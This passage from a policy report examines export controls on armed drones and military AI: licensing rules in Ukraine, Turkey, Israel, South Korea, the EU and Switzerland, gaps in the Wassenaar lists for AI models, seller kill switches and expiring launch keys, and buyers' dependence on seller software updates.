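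Ukraine's State Service for Export Control can demand an end-use check after delivery, according to World Law Group, but neither that account nor CMS mentions a right for Ukrainian inspectors to enter a foreign base. A supplier that learns of an unauthorised transfer must immediately tell the State Service and the security service, even if the goods left Ukraine long ago.

Ukraine's strongest penalty is to suspend or cancel the permit. Grounds for cancellation include false information, a breach of the state guarantees and a risk of unauthorised re-export. Cancellation stops shipments that have not yet left, but it does not bring back delivered drones or remove a factory's ability to build them. If a foreign company passes the goods on and the Ukrainian supplier could not have known, the State Service holds that the foreign company answers to the authorities in its own jurisdiction. In the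 Danish case, Ukraine would have to rely on Danish prosecutors. If the buyer's army had passed the drones on with its government's approval, there would probably be nobody to prosecute.

The resolution had hardly any effect in its first three months. Laichter reported in late September that the State Service had issued no permits under it, because the lists of eligible countries and critical goods were still unfinished. An interview on 2 October with Davyd Aloian, who chairs the Interagency Commission at the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, still began from the lack of permits. Manufacturers blame the terms as well as the missing lists. In LB.ua's *Five flaws in Ukraine's arms export decree* (2026), Ihor Fedirko of the Ukrainian Council of Gunsmiths, an industry association, says that contracts below 15 million hryvnias, about $334,000, cannot use the fast route unless they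 are for components. Foreign armies usually order a few units for trials first, so this excludes many first orders.

Exports have continued under the older procedure, in which the Interagency Commission reviews each application. Чиренко reported on 10 October that the commission had handled more than 400 applications since February and approved over 90% of them, and that 18 companies had obtained permits to sell finished weapons. The high approval rate may mean that the checks are lenient, or that firms apply only when they expect to succeed. In August, Fedirko counted no more than ten small export contracts by private firms, so many permits have probably not led to a sale.

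### What Turkey, Israel, South Korea and EU states require

Turkey controls military exports under Law No. 5201 of 2004 and a 2007 regulation. It reported to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) that exporters apply to the defence ministry, which controls transfers together with the general staff and the foreign ministry. The Turkish Ministry of Trade says its officials mainly assess the destination, end use and end user. According to a summary by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the foreign ministry also advises on re-export applications but issues no licences.

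The evidence here does not show what a foreign buyer of Turkish drones has to sign. In December 2021, after the United States reportedly raised humanitarian concerns about Turkish drones in Ethiopia, Ankara replied, according to unofficial reports, that it attaches humanitarian provisions to its arms sales. *Strengthening Turkish Policy on Drone Exports* (Coşkun 2022) urged the government to announce such provisions at the outset, not only when critics press it, and to make end-user agreements binding. Coşkun also criticised then foreign minister Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu for responding to Ukraine's first combat use of a Turkish drone by saying that drones belong to Ukraine once sold. Turkey itself protests when its allies' weapons reach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which it fights as a terrorist group. The minister's statement does not prove that Turkey imposes no conditions, since a government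 may write conditions into a contract and prefer not to discuss them in public.

Israel controls sales earlier than most states. Under a 2007 law, a firm needs one licence to market a defence product to a foreign customer and another to export it, so the defence ministry can stop a deal before the buyer has spent months negotiating. The ministry keeps its end-user certificates for weapons confidential.

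Israel's defense ministry has revealed some of its terms for selling cyber and intelligence systems. In December 2021, after reports that governments had used Israeli spyware against journalists and politicians, it tightened the declaration that buyers of these systems must sign. Reuters reported that buyers would have to promise to use the systems only against terrorism and serious crime, and that Israel could restrict or disconnect the system of a state that broke this promise. The declaration does not cover drones or loitering munitions, but it shows that a seller can write both a permitted use and a technical penalty into a software sale.

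South Korea's Defense Acquisition Program Administration licenses weapons exports, and unlicensed exporters face prison or fines. Its end-user certificates are seldom public, but in November 2022 the defence ministry confirmed talks on selling artillery shells to the United States on the premise that American forces would be the end user, because South Korea did not want to arm Ukraine directly. On paper, this condition kept the Korean shells from going to Ukraine. It did not stop the United States from sending Ukraine its own shells and refilling its stocks with Korean ones, because an end-user certificate covers only the goods the buyer receives.

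EU states license arms exports nationally under common criteria, and differ most in what they do after delivery. Germany requires some buyers to accept inspections on their territory and carried out the first in India in 2017. These inspections have concentrated on small arms, whose serial numbers an inspector can compare with a delivery list. This works less well for loitering munitions, because the buyer can say that a missing one has exploded. Turkey, Israel and South Korea do not publish results of any inspections in buyer countries.

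Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has shown that strict re-export consent can work, but at a cost to the seller. In June 2022 Bern refused to let Germany send Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition, and refused to let Denmark send 22 armoured vehicles. In February 2023 it stopped Spain from sending two anti-aircraft guns. Swiss arms exports then fell sharply in 2023 and 2024, and some manufacturers began moving production abroad. On 29 November 2026, 54.3% of voters chose to end the rule that every buyer must obtain Swiss consent before re-exporting. According to Militarnyi's *Switzerland Will Ease Arms Export Restrictions, But Not for Ukraine* (2026), existing buyers' signed promises stay in force, and Bern will still demand a ban on re-export if it sees a high risk that the goods will end up in Ukraine.

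### How AI fits the control lists

Before any of these conditions apply, someone has to decide whether the product needs a licence. Most exporters work from the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996 to coordinate controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members adopt the lists by consensus and apply them through their own laws. Armed drones and guided munitions are on the munitions list, so a firm needs a licence to export a complete weapon, with or without AI.

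The difficulty comes when a seller supplies a model or a data set without a weapon, as Ukraine and Germany's Helsing may increasingly do. Kolja Brockmann's 2026 analysis of this problem for SIPRI explains that the munitions list has separate tests for software and technology. The lists cover software if they name it, or if its maker "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a blueprint or technical assistance. Controls cover it only if it is "required" for the listed item to reach its controlled performance or functions.

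Both tests depend on a close connection to a particular weapon, and that connection grows stronger as developers build a model. The initial learning algorithm is usually public and has many uses, so it rarely counts as "required", even if a controlled model results from it. Training data comes closer, because the way people select and label pictures reveals what they want the model to do. Thousands of pictures of armoured vehicles under camouflage nets, labelled by type, have few civilian uses. A finished model that finds those vehicles and passes steering commands to a loitering munition has an even clearer purpose. Brockmann recommends looking for such signs of intent at each stage, but finds that some states apply "specially designed" strictly and others leniently.

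Export control lists usually don't cover general-purpose models, because nobody designed them for a weapon. The lists also generally exempt software and information in the public domain, including public models. A buyer could import a drone with an ordinary camera, download a free object-recognition model and retrain it on its own pictures of tanks. The seller's licence would cover the drone, but no licence would cover the model that finds targets. Export authorities can restrict some unlisted products through catch-all controls, but these mainly concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. Most buyers of military AI are not under such an embargo.

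Officials also struggle to see these exports happen, because nothing passes through customs when a firm uploads a model or a foreign engineer logs in to a server and copies it. Brockmann notes that authorities have to rely on investigations after the fact, including audits that use digital forensics, and that some firms and researchers do not realise they are exporters. If a firm sells a drone that needs an operator's approval and later sends a software update that removes this step, the most important change to the weapon comes after the shipment was approved. The update may need its own licence, but the authority would have to know about it.

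Brockmann proposes four measures. States could declare which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. They could publish guidance on when a model or data set meets the two tests. They could add specific AI technologies, such as facial recognition systems, to the Wassenaar or EU lists, with technical parameters that make classification easier. And they could extend controls on military end use to more high-risk destinations.

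The guidance would be the easiest to achieve, because any state can publish its own reading of the tests right away. New Wassenaar entries would need the agreement of every member, including Russia. In a 2025 SIPRI paper on facial recognition, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta found that the multilateral systems for agreeing new controls are under significant strain, and that states are often unwilling to control technology that is common in civilian products. The objection about civilian products is weaker for fully autonomous weapons, which have no civilian market. But a control on "integration" would cover the firm that installs a model in a weapon and probably miss the firm that sold the model for general use.

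### What the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU's rules demand

The Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013, requires its members to assess each export before they approve it. A state must refuse if the sale would break a UN arms embargo, or if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases it must weigh the risk that the weapons will undermine peace or contribute to serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. It must also consider measures that could reduce the risk, and refuse if an "overriding" risk remains. If new information appears after approval, the treaty only encourages the state to reassess.

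The treaty covers eight categories of weapons, including combat aircraft and missiles, along with their ammunition and many of their parts, but it does not list software. A recognition model sold inside a missile is covered as part of the missile, but the same model sold separately probably is not. The treaty also has no test for autonomy. An official could still refuse to license an autonomous weapon because it might hit civilians, but would have to make that argument case by case.

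EU governments follow stricter rules, the Council's Common Position of 2008. Its eight criteria include human rights in the buying country, the danger of prolonging a conflict, regional stability and the risk of diversion. Governments must refuse an export if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment for internal repression or serious violations of humanitarian law. They may license an export only if they have reliable prior knowledge of its end use, which generally means a thoroughly checked end-user certificate. If a sale allows production abroad, as Ukraine's Drone Deals may, they must also consider who might eventually receive the finished product.

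EU governments inform each other when they refuse an export licence. For three years after a refusal, any member that wants to approve an essentially identical sale must first consult the government that turned it down. This makes it harder for a buyer to get from one member what another has denied. But each government decides for itself, and no EU authority can overrule its decision.

| Exporter | Arms Trade Treaty | Wassenaar Arrangement | EU Common Position |
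|---|---|---|---|
| EU states | Members | Members, except Cyprus | Binding |
| South Korea | Member | Member | Does not apply |
| Turkey | Signed, not ratified | Member | Does not apply |
| Ukraine | Signed, not ratified | Member | Does not apply |
| Israel | Signed, not ratified | Not a member; uses its lists | Does not apply |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed, not ratified | Not a member | Does not apply |
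| India | Not signed | Member | Does not apply |
| Iran | Voted against it in 2013 | Not a member | Does not apply |

The table shows each state's position on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2025. A state that has signed but not ratified the treaty should not defeat its purpose, but does not have to carry out its risk assessments. The treaty therefore fully binds South Korea and the EU states, which have ratified it, but not Turkey, Israel or Ukraine, which have only signed. Those three make many of the best-known armed drones and loitering munitions. The Wassenaar Arrangement is politically important but not legally binding, and each member decides for itself which buyers to refuse. Turkey also belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts drones by range and payload, regardless of what their software can do.

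### Whether any sale requires a person in control

None of these exporters has published a condition of sale that requires the buyer to keep a person in control of strikes. Ukraine's four guarantees cover ownership, resale, quantities and reporting. The Arms Trade Treaty and the EU's criteria concern the buyer's conduct in general. Brockmann finds no convention or clear norm on autonomy that translates into an export-control obligation.

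Such a condition may still exist, since contracts and end-user certificates are confidential. Turkey's reported humanitarian provisions could include one, although nothing public suggests that they do. STM describes its Kargu munition as entirely under operator control, but this description places no duty on the buyer. The password step on the Super aEgis II gun turret came from customers who wanted safeguards, not from a South Korean rule.

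The nearest precedents concern surveillance. Israel's declaration for cyber systems limits what a buyer may use the software for. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lets governments demand a licence for unlisted cyber-surveillance products if the buyer may use them for internal repression. A government could adapt either approach to weapons by making buyers promise that an operator will approve each target, or that an autonomous mode will attack only military vehicles inside a set area.

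A promise that an operator will approve strikes would be harder to check than a ban on resale. If a drone turns up in a country it wasn't sold to, its wreckage and serial numbers can identify the buyer. A strike an operator approved can leave the same wreckage as one the software chose by itself, and the records that would distinguish them are usually in the buyer's ground station.

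## Can a seller track or switch off a weapon after the sale?

A seller can track a weapon and switch it off after the sale if it equips the weapon for this before delivery. Phones and hire cars already use much of the technology. It is harder to find out which exporters use it. Turkish officials have spoken on the record about trackers and control software in exported drones, while Baykar's chief technology officer has only hinted at a means of control. For other exporters, most of the available information is rumour or advertising.

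### How the controls work

A kill switch in the strict sense is a command that the seller sends to a weapon it has already delivered. On a drone, the onboard computer checks the message's digital signature to confirm that the seller sent it, then blocks the next engine start or turns the aircraft back to base. The command needs an open path from the seller to the drone. A large drone may have a satellite link that provides one, but crews fly many smaller drones by direct radio from a nearby ground station, so the seller would have to go through equipment that the buyer owns and may never connect to an outside network. If jamming blocks the message, the weapon keeps working.

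A seller that controls the satellite service has the simpler option of stopping it. In February 2024 Turkey's transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said Turkey would be able to control its drones all over the world through the satellites of Türksat, a state-owned operator. Daily Sabah's *Safety of Turkish UAVs fortified with Türksat satellite control* (2024) quotes him as adding that outsiders could no longer interfere. Uraloğlu was talking about protecting Turkish drones, and gave no sign that Ankara would use the satellites against a customer. But any foreign army that flies its drones over Türksat depends on the Turkish state for the service. If Turkey suspended it, the army's crews would have to go back to direct radio, and their drones would lose range but still fly.

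A geofence needs only a map in the drone's memory and a reading of its position, so it works without a link to the seller. If jamming blocks that reading, the drone must either lock or carry on, unless it can also navigate by camera. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s Baykar tests K2 swarm kamikaze drones for first time* (2026) reports that the K2 can operate under GPS jamming. A drone that can reach a target without satellite navigation could also detect when it has crossed a boundary.

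The seller needs to update the map only when it changes where the weapon may go. A map that only bars the weapon from the seller's own territory would rarely need updating, so it is the easiest protection to maintain for a government that worries about its exports being used against it. It would not protect the seller's soldiers stationed abroad, of whom Turkey has many.

Sellers can also write limits on targets into the software. A recognition model might label the seller's own vehicles as friendly so that the guidance software does not steer towards them. Jamming does not affect this control because it runs entirely on board, but the seller has to send a new model whenever its forces change their equipment. The model may also be unable to tell the two sides' vehicles apart by appearance. Turkey and Greece both have German-made Leopard 2 tanks, so a Turkish munition that avoided every Leopard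 would avoid Greek ones too. The control has no effect on a drone like the TB2, whose crew chooses the target through the camera.

It is easier for a seller to disable one of a weapon's functions than to prevent its use against particular targets. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2022 that the United States had secretly altered the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. The alteration worked without a signal from Washington. It is one of the better-documented hidden limits in a recent arms transfer, although the supplier was a superpower and the weapons were a gift.

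Location reporting tells the seller where a weapon is but does not stop it. A tracker reads its position from navigation satellites and sends it through a satellite modem or phone network, or stores it until a technician downloads it during maintenance. Jamming leaves gaps in the record, but so does a metal hangar, so a missing report is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of a breach. Trackers suit large drones, which are few and expensive, better than loitering munitions, which usually lie unpowered in a crate until launch.

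The location record also shows where the buyer keeps its drones and how often it flies them, and a buyer at war may not trust the seller to keep this from the enemy.

### Why autonomy and remote control conflict

Helsing says its HX-2 drone can fight without a communications link. A drone operating that way cannot receive an order to stop, so the seller's last reliable chance to intervene is before launch.

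According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), a Russian Molniya drone carrying an Nvidia computer chose its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drone was not an export, but the attack illustrates the problem. If the drone was flying without a link when it chose its target, neither its crew nor its maker could have called it off.

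A designer could instead make the drone abort unless it keeps receiving a permission signal. Any jammer that blocked the signal would then protect the target, and buyers pay for these drones because they resist jamming. A separate receiver for stop orders would avoid this problem, because the drone would continue its attack unless it received one. But stop orders would not get through heavy jamming, and the receiver would give the enemy another channel to attack.

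Sellers keep more control over drones that return from their missions. A Kizilelma has to land for fuel and weapons, and a lock in its ground equipment could keep it there. A Harop that finds a target destroys itself in the attack, so it never comes back to be locked. Geofences and target limits still apply in flight, but they reflect what the seller expected when it wrote them. If the buyer starts a war that nobody foresaw, a geofence set two years earlier may cover the wrong area.

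### Keys that last 30 days

Expiring keys let a seller block a drone's launch, without having to reach the drone in flight. Suppose an exporter sells 60 drones that start only with a valid 30-day digital key. A server in the seller's country issues new keys over a data connection, and the buyer loads them at the ground station, two drones a day. If the buyer then bombs a town, the seller can stop issuing keys.

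No drone stops working that morning. Two keys run out on the first day and two more each day after, so the buyer still has 30 of its 60 drones working after 15 days and none after 30. The drones last about 15 days on average, which gives the buyer roughly 900 drone-days of use over the month out of a possible 1,800. The buyer can also fly the remaining drones harder.

If all the keys expired on the same date, a seller that stopped renewing them just before then would ground the whole fleet overnight, while one that stopped just after would have no effect for about four weeks.

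Jamming at the front hardly matters here, because the drones do not need to contact the seller once they have their keys. The weak point is the connection between the buyer's ground station and the server. If it breaks, no new keys arrive, just as if the seller had refused to send them. Keys that expire sooner therefore let the seller cut off the drones faster but give the buyer less time to repair a fault.

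The table below compares three key lifetimes for the same fleet, with renewals spread evenly. The longest is close to the interval in a 2014 Slashdot post, *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, which suggested renewing the codes for tanks every six months or so. The last column assumes a war of 44 days, the length of Azerbaijan's 2020 war against Armenia, in which the seller refuses to renew keys from the first day.

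| Key lasts | Average drone stops after | Last drone stops after | Drones locked after 5 days without renewals | Drones locked at the end of a 44-day war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 43 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 10 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 180 days | 90 days | 180 days | about 2 of 60 | about 15 of 60 |

With six-month keys, the buyer could have fought that whole war and lost the use of only a quarter of its drones. With weekly keys, a five-day server failure would have grounded most of the fleet, even if the seller supported the war.

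A seller could give the buyer a margin for faults by letting it renew each key 15 days before it expires. If the buyer always renewed that early, a server failure of up to two weeks would lock no drones. But if the seller refused to renew the keys, the drones would also take longer to lock. The first would stop only after 15 days, and the average one after about 22.

The server also becomes a target, because the buyer's enemy can ground the fleet by disabling the server for long enough, without shooting at any drones. An exporter with many customers would probably serve several of them from the same system, so an attack meant for one could disarm others. The seller would also have given one side a reason to attack its networks, though it may have wanted to stay out of the war.

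### What Turkish officials have said

The evidence about Turkey comes mainly from three interviews, which later accounts have often made sound more definite than they were. In the first, on 17 December 2021, the interviewer asked İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, whether other countries could attack Turkey with the armed drones it had sold them. He replied, with a grin, that "Turkey will not take a step that will put itself at risk". He also said that export versions differ from those the Turkish military flies, and that firms design weapons to specifications set for each client.

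UAS Vision, a drone news site, reposted an account of the interview by Nordic Monitor, an outlet run by exiled Turkish journalists who are critical of the government. The term "kill switch" came from Nordic Monitor, which inferred it from Demir's words. Later writing, some of it scholarly, credits Demir with revealing one.

Demir's words fit other explanations equally well. An export drone may differ because it has a weaker camera or different radio codes. Turkey could feel safe because it sells only to friendly governments, or because its air defence crews know the drone well. If there is a technical limit, it need not work remotely, since a geofence around Turkey would support his assurance. Demir also had a reason to sound confident, since Carnegie Endowment (2022) dates Washington's reported complaint about Ethiopia to the same month.

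Selçuk Bayraktar, Baykar's chairman and chief technology officer, spoke to the Turkish channel TV100 about a year later. The account on the company's website, dated 6 January 2023, covers the Kizilelma and the company's history but not control of drones after their sale (Baykar, 2023). *Bayraktar hints at kill switch in combat drones*, published by the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that he first said Baykar sells only to countries with close relations or a strategic alliance with Turkey. According to RT, he then said, "Only those who develop that technology dominate the software," but did not elaborate.

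A second article on UAS Vision, which credits the news distributor MENAFN and a site called Defence View, quotes Bayraktar making a much stronger claim: "We can take control of all UAVs sold by us" and turn them against their owners in the air. Neither of the other two accounts contains this line. Its absence from the text on Baykar's website means little, since a company would not advertise such a thing. RT's omission gives more reason to doubt the quotation. Ukraine was flying Baykar's drones against Russia at the time, and RT built its whole story around a possible kill switch, so it had good reason to print an outright admission.

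The article has other weaknesses. It says operators might control the drones by "medium waves", the band used for AM radio, which is useless for carrying a drone's video. It also speculates that Turkey might have been directing Ukrainian strikes. Only a recording of the broadcast could settle whether Bayraktar said the line, and until one is found, the quote should not count as evidence.

Errors of this kind accumulate as people copy from page to page. Robotics Press' *Deep Signal* dates the interview to 9 July 2025, two and a half years late, and says Baykar's technology chief "confirms" a remote kill switch across more than 800 exported TB2s, but it quotes the same vague words about high-tech devices. A reader who finds both dates could easily conclude that Bayraktar confirmed the claim twice.

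Bayraktar had made a similar point about software before. In an earlier talk, which the Turkish aviation site Haber Aero reported some time after Turkey's 2018 operation in Afrin, Bayraktar told a Turkish audience that whatever software is in an aircraft's computer controls the aircraft. Bayraktar warned that if a weapon's software is not yours, it will one day hit you. The point was that Turkey should design its own weapons, so the TV100 remark may also have been a slogan about technological independence. Still, Baykar's customers now depend on software that is not their own, as Bayraktar warned Turks not to do.

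Baykar could build controls into the systems it sells. A company representative told Haber Aero that it exports ground systems, communications, network software and command centres along with the aircraft, so it supplies nearly every part that could contain a control.

Mustafa Murat Şeker, deputy head of the defence industry agency, gave the most specific account in July 2024. He said that exported drones carry GPS trackers, which let Turkey check that the buyer has not resold them or moved them from approved locations. He added that sensitive products have additional software for tracking and control, and he also mentioned end-use agreements. Şeker was a serving official describing current practice, and the trackers' purpose matches Turkey's written conditions on resale.

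"Control" could mean a remote lock, a geofence, or just a record that technicians read during maintenance. It is unclear from Şeker's account which products have the software or whether buyers know about it.

The evidence is therefore good for trackers on some exported drones, fair for some form of software control, and weak for a remote kill switch. None of these accounts cites a contract, a buyer who found a device, or an engineer who examined one. A seller can also benefit from hinting at a kill switch that doesn't exist, because a customer that believes in it may behave as if it were real, and the seller never has to prove it.

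### Claims about other countries' weapons

Baykar has itself accused a competitor of hidden limits. In 2022 its general manager, Haluk Bayraktar, told Nikkei Asia about a conversation with an official from a country that had bought Chinese drones. According to Haber Aero's Turkish report of the interview, the official said the drones flew in the opposite direction when they neared the Chinese border, and suspected that software kept them out of Chinese airspace. Bayraktar said that if the story was true, such hidden limits were "completely unacceptable".

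The story is third-hand, from an unnamed official of an unnamed country, and Bayraktar, who told it, is a rival of the Chinese manufacturers. In the same interview, he said that many customers had retired their Chinese drones after buying the TB2. A geofence would explain the behaviour and would not be hard to build. The Chinese company DJI put map boundaries around airports into its consumer drones for years. But many drones also return home automatically when they lose contact with their operator. Mountains or jamming near a border could cut the link, and from the ground station this would look much the same as a geofence.

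Haluk Bayraktar was speaking to a foreign newspaper, while Demir and Selçuk Bayraktar were reassuring Turks on Turkish television. Turks wanted to hear that Turkey keeps some control over its exports, and foreign customers wanted to hear that it doesn't. Haluk Bayraktar objected to hidden limits, so the statements are compatible if Turkey tells its buyers about the limits.

Israel has declared a right to disconnect the cyber systems it sells, but no equivalent is publicly known for its drones or loitering munitions. The nearest thing is an allegation, in emails from the US consultancy Stratfor that WikiLeaks published in 2012, that Israel gave Russia the data-link codes of drones it had sold to Georgia in exchange for codes to Iranian air-defence systems. The claim came from a source, and the emails contain no proof. If it were true, Israel's control would have come only from knowing how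 the drones' radio link worked.

Ukrainian makers advertise their weapons as free of such controls. In October 2026 Fire Point, which makes long-range drones and missiles, wrote on social media that most Western weaponry comes with a kill switch. Fire Point's *Most Western weaponry comes with a hidden catch* (2026) defines the term very broadly, to include firmware updates, encryption keys, targeting data and even a supplier's refusal to deliver missiles. The company says its own weapons have an open architecture and no remote vendor control. The claim is advertising, and nobody outside the company has published a test of it. By Fire Point's definition, almost any seller that customers rely on for support would have a kill switch, probably including Fire Point. The long argument over whether Washington could switch off other countries' F-35 fighters is similar because it mostly concerns updates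 and parts.

Ukraine's government does not appear to require technical controls either, since none of its four guarantees calls for a device in the weapon.

Stories of hidden switches in Western exports are much older. Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) states as fact that France put processors in exported military equipment that it could shut down remotely. IEEE Spectrum had published a similar story in 2008, based on the word of one unnamed American contractor. The Slashdot post repeats another, that Margaret Thatcher obtained codes from France to disable Argentina's Exocet missiles during the Falklands War of 1982. Exocets sank HMS Sheffield in early May. If Britain did get such codes, they did not stop the missiles from sinking the Atlantic Conveyor three weeks later or damaging HMS Glamorgan in June.

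### Zittrain's case for an open kill switch

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, proposed a kill switch that would be open, unlike the ones discussed so far, which sellers may have hidden. In June 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and American equipment for about three army divisions. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, an essay for Scientific American, Zittrain (2014) pointed out that people could already disable their stolen phones, and asked why the owner of a stolen tank could not do the same.

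Under the essay's preferred design, any weapon with onboard electronics would stop working after a set date unless it received a coded renewal signal from a satellite. Renewals would arrive routinely until someone reported the weapon stolen. Zittrain modeled the idea on American nuclear weapons, which no one can activate without specific codes. The essay also mentions a proposal to limit Stinger anti-aircraft missiles by GPS so that Syrian rebels could use them only in Syria.

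Zittrain considers three possible holders of a weapon's off switch. The easiest case is the buyer. In 2014, a switch held by Baghdad would have let it disable the captured vehicles that ISIS was parading. The seller and buyer want the same thing here, and the switch serves as protection against theft. If the seller holds the switch, weapons become "a service rather than a product", and the buyer has to worry about the seller as well as whoever might steal the weapon. The most radical choice is the UN Security Council. Zittrain accepts that Russia or China would usually veto the switch's use, but thinks the Council might agree in rare cases such as its arms embargo on al-Qaeda.

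The essay itself raises the most serious objection, that the switch might disable a weapon when it should not. Tanks start without a key because a crew under fire can lose one. The security expert Bruce Schneier drew attention to the essay in *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), where a reader commented that an enemy who found a single error could make a weapon useless to its rightful users too. Zittrain answered the objection in Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, saying that an expiry date is safer than an off command because an enemy who broke into the system could at most keep a weapon running past its date.

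That reply covers forged commands but not blocked renewals. As the 30-day example shows, an enemy that blocks new keys for long enough can disable the weapon without breaking the code. Longer-lasting keys reduce this danger, but they also mean a thief or a misbehaving buyer can keep using the weapon for months.

A second objection is that a determined thief who has the weapon in a workshop will eventually get past any lock. Zittrain conceded to Popular Science that no safeguard is foolproof, but argued that the delay is still worth having. It is worth more against insurgents, who have few engineers, than against a state with its own arms industry. The cost of a lock is a smaller obstacle than it was for the cheap missiles of the past. Modern Diplomacy argues that the price objection weakens as weapons become larger and more expensive, although it is stronger again for attack drones that cost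 a few hundred dollars.

The buyer's trust is harder to win. In an interview with Johnson and Alluri (2015), in *Should weapons have a kill switch?*, Zittrain regretted the name and said the proposal was for "a perfectly open one", which buyers would accept as a feature. Zittrain also suspected that sellers would rarely use any secret switches already in service, because using one would destroy every other customer's trust. The Turkish evidence therefore needs caution, because if sellers save secret switches for emergencies, the lack of a known use is not strong evidence that none exist.

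Zittrain also worried that a switch could increase the arms trade. Governments that believed they could prevent the worst uses might approve sales they would otherwise refuse, and the world would be worse off if buyers then learned to get around the control. An official in Ankara or Seoul who is unsure about a customer could likewise approve a sale because the weapon has a tracker, even though a tracker cannot stop an attack.

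Zittrain's proposal depended on American market power. He expected that many buyers would turn elsewhere if the seller could switch off their weapons, but that others might find that only the United States would sell to them. Fewer buyers are in that position now that Turkey sells armed drones to dozens of states and a Ukrainian company advertises weapons without an off switch.

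## How much does a buyer depend on the seller after delivery?

How much a buyer needs the seller after delivery depends mainly on how fast the enemy adapts and on whether anyone else makes the rockets, parts and software. The best evidence about software comes from Ukraine, where both armies change their drones every few weeks or months. Few other customers fight an enemy like that, so for most of them rockets and repairs probably matter more than software. Manufacturers talk about this dependence far more openly than about kill switches, because they sell support.

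### Why the software goes out of date

Recognition models become less accurate as the enemy changes how its vehicles look. In the 2025 CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar lists inflatable tanks, fake artillery and better camouflage among the main problems for target recognition. Fog, snow and darkness also make the cameras less effective. Ukrainian developers respond by frequently retraining their models on new combat footage.

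Before an army can load a retrained model onto its drones, troops must record the new vehicle or disguise, someone must label the images, and engineers must train and test the model. The developers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then they upgrade every station remotely. A foreign buyer of such a system would have to send its recordings to the seller and wait, unless it had the training tools and people who could use them.

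Ukrainian firms make retraining easier by building small models for narrow tasks, which run on cheap chips and need fewer training images. A buyer with a few good engineers could probably maintain such a model itself. But Bondar found that the firms also encrypt the drones' software so that Russia cannot copy it from a wreck. The encryption locks out customers too, unless the maker gives them the keys.

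Radio links become outdated for the same reason. The American company Skydio built its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements dating from the early 2010s, with fixed radio frequencies. Russian jammers cut its connection. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a new model, the X10D. An army that owned only X2s would have had to replace them to get the fix.

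Software updates cannot address some changes on the battlefield. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes electronic warfare in Ukraine as a continuous contest in software, but also finds that jamming lost much of its effect in 2024, when drones began to trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the signal without radio. After that, a drone with a cable could resist jamming as well as one with a jam-resistant radio that a buyer had paid extra for.

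### How often drones change in Ukraine

According to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), new battlefield technology stayed in service for about seven months before being replaced in 2022, five or six months in 2023, three to four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. In *Quantum Systems and Recce-Strike in Ukraine's Drone Warfare* (Ukraine's Arms Monitor), a representative of the German firm Quantum Systems says that some software patches go out the same day and that its Vector reconnaissance drone gets an improvement every four to six weeks. At that rate, a customer that lost the firm's support would miss about nine to thirteen rounds of improvement in a year.

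Nordot reported that the British company Evolve Dynamics updated its Sky Mantis reconnaissance drone 85 times in two and a half years, which is about once every 11 days. The company sends parts and software directly to military units, which make the changes themselves where they can, according to The Star's *Helping to keep Ukraine's drones in the sky* (2024).

Other estimates are slower. Maria Berlinska, who heads the Ukrainian project Victory Drones, said in September 2026 that technology at the front can change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA, a Washington research institute, that one side usually needs a few months, but sometimes only a few weeks, to counter the other's new technology. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes development cycles lasting weeks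 or even days. These estimates probably measure different things. A software patch may take a day and a new radio several weeks, while a new class of weapon takes months.

None of these figures measures how much a weapon loses by missing an update. The nearest evidence concerns air defence. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that nearly half of Russia's new jet-powered attack drones escaped interception at the beginning of summer 2026. A few months later, the Ukrainian General Staff put the interception rate at 77.4%. Software can explain only part of that recovery, because new interceptors and better-trained crews also contributed. But a country that had bought Ukraine's air defences in the spring and received no changes since would probably still have the early-summer interception rate.

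New weapons need support too. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders of Helsing's HX-2 attack drone. According to European Pravda, Bloomberg's sources said that jamming near the front cut the links between the drones and their operators, and that Germany, which pays for the drones, would not order more until Ukraine showed interest. Chomsky, in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, notes a further allegation that some delivered drones lacked features described as standard. Helsing rejected the report and told DW that Ukrainian soldiers were testing the HX-2 alongside its staff at the front. Whoever is right, a buyer would find it harder to correct such faults without the maker's engineers nearby.

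Makers are trying to get software updates to soldiers faster. Stark has worked with IBM on a system that installs new software on its drones in the combat zone, according to UNN's *German drones for Ukraine to receive "express updates" directly on the battlefield*. Stark presumably still decides what goes into the updates.

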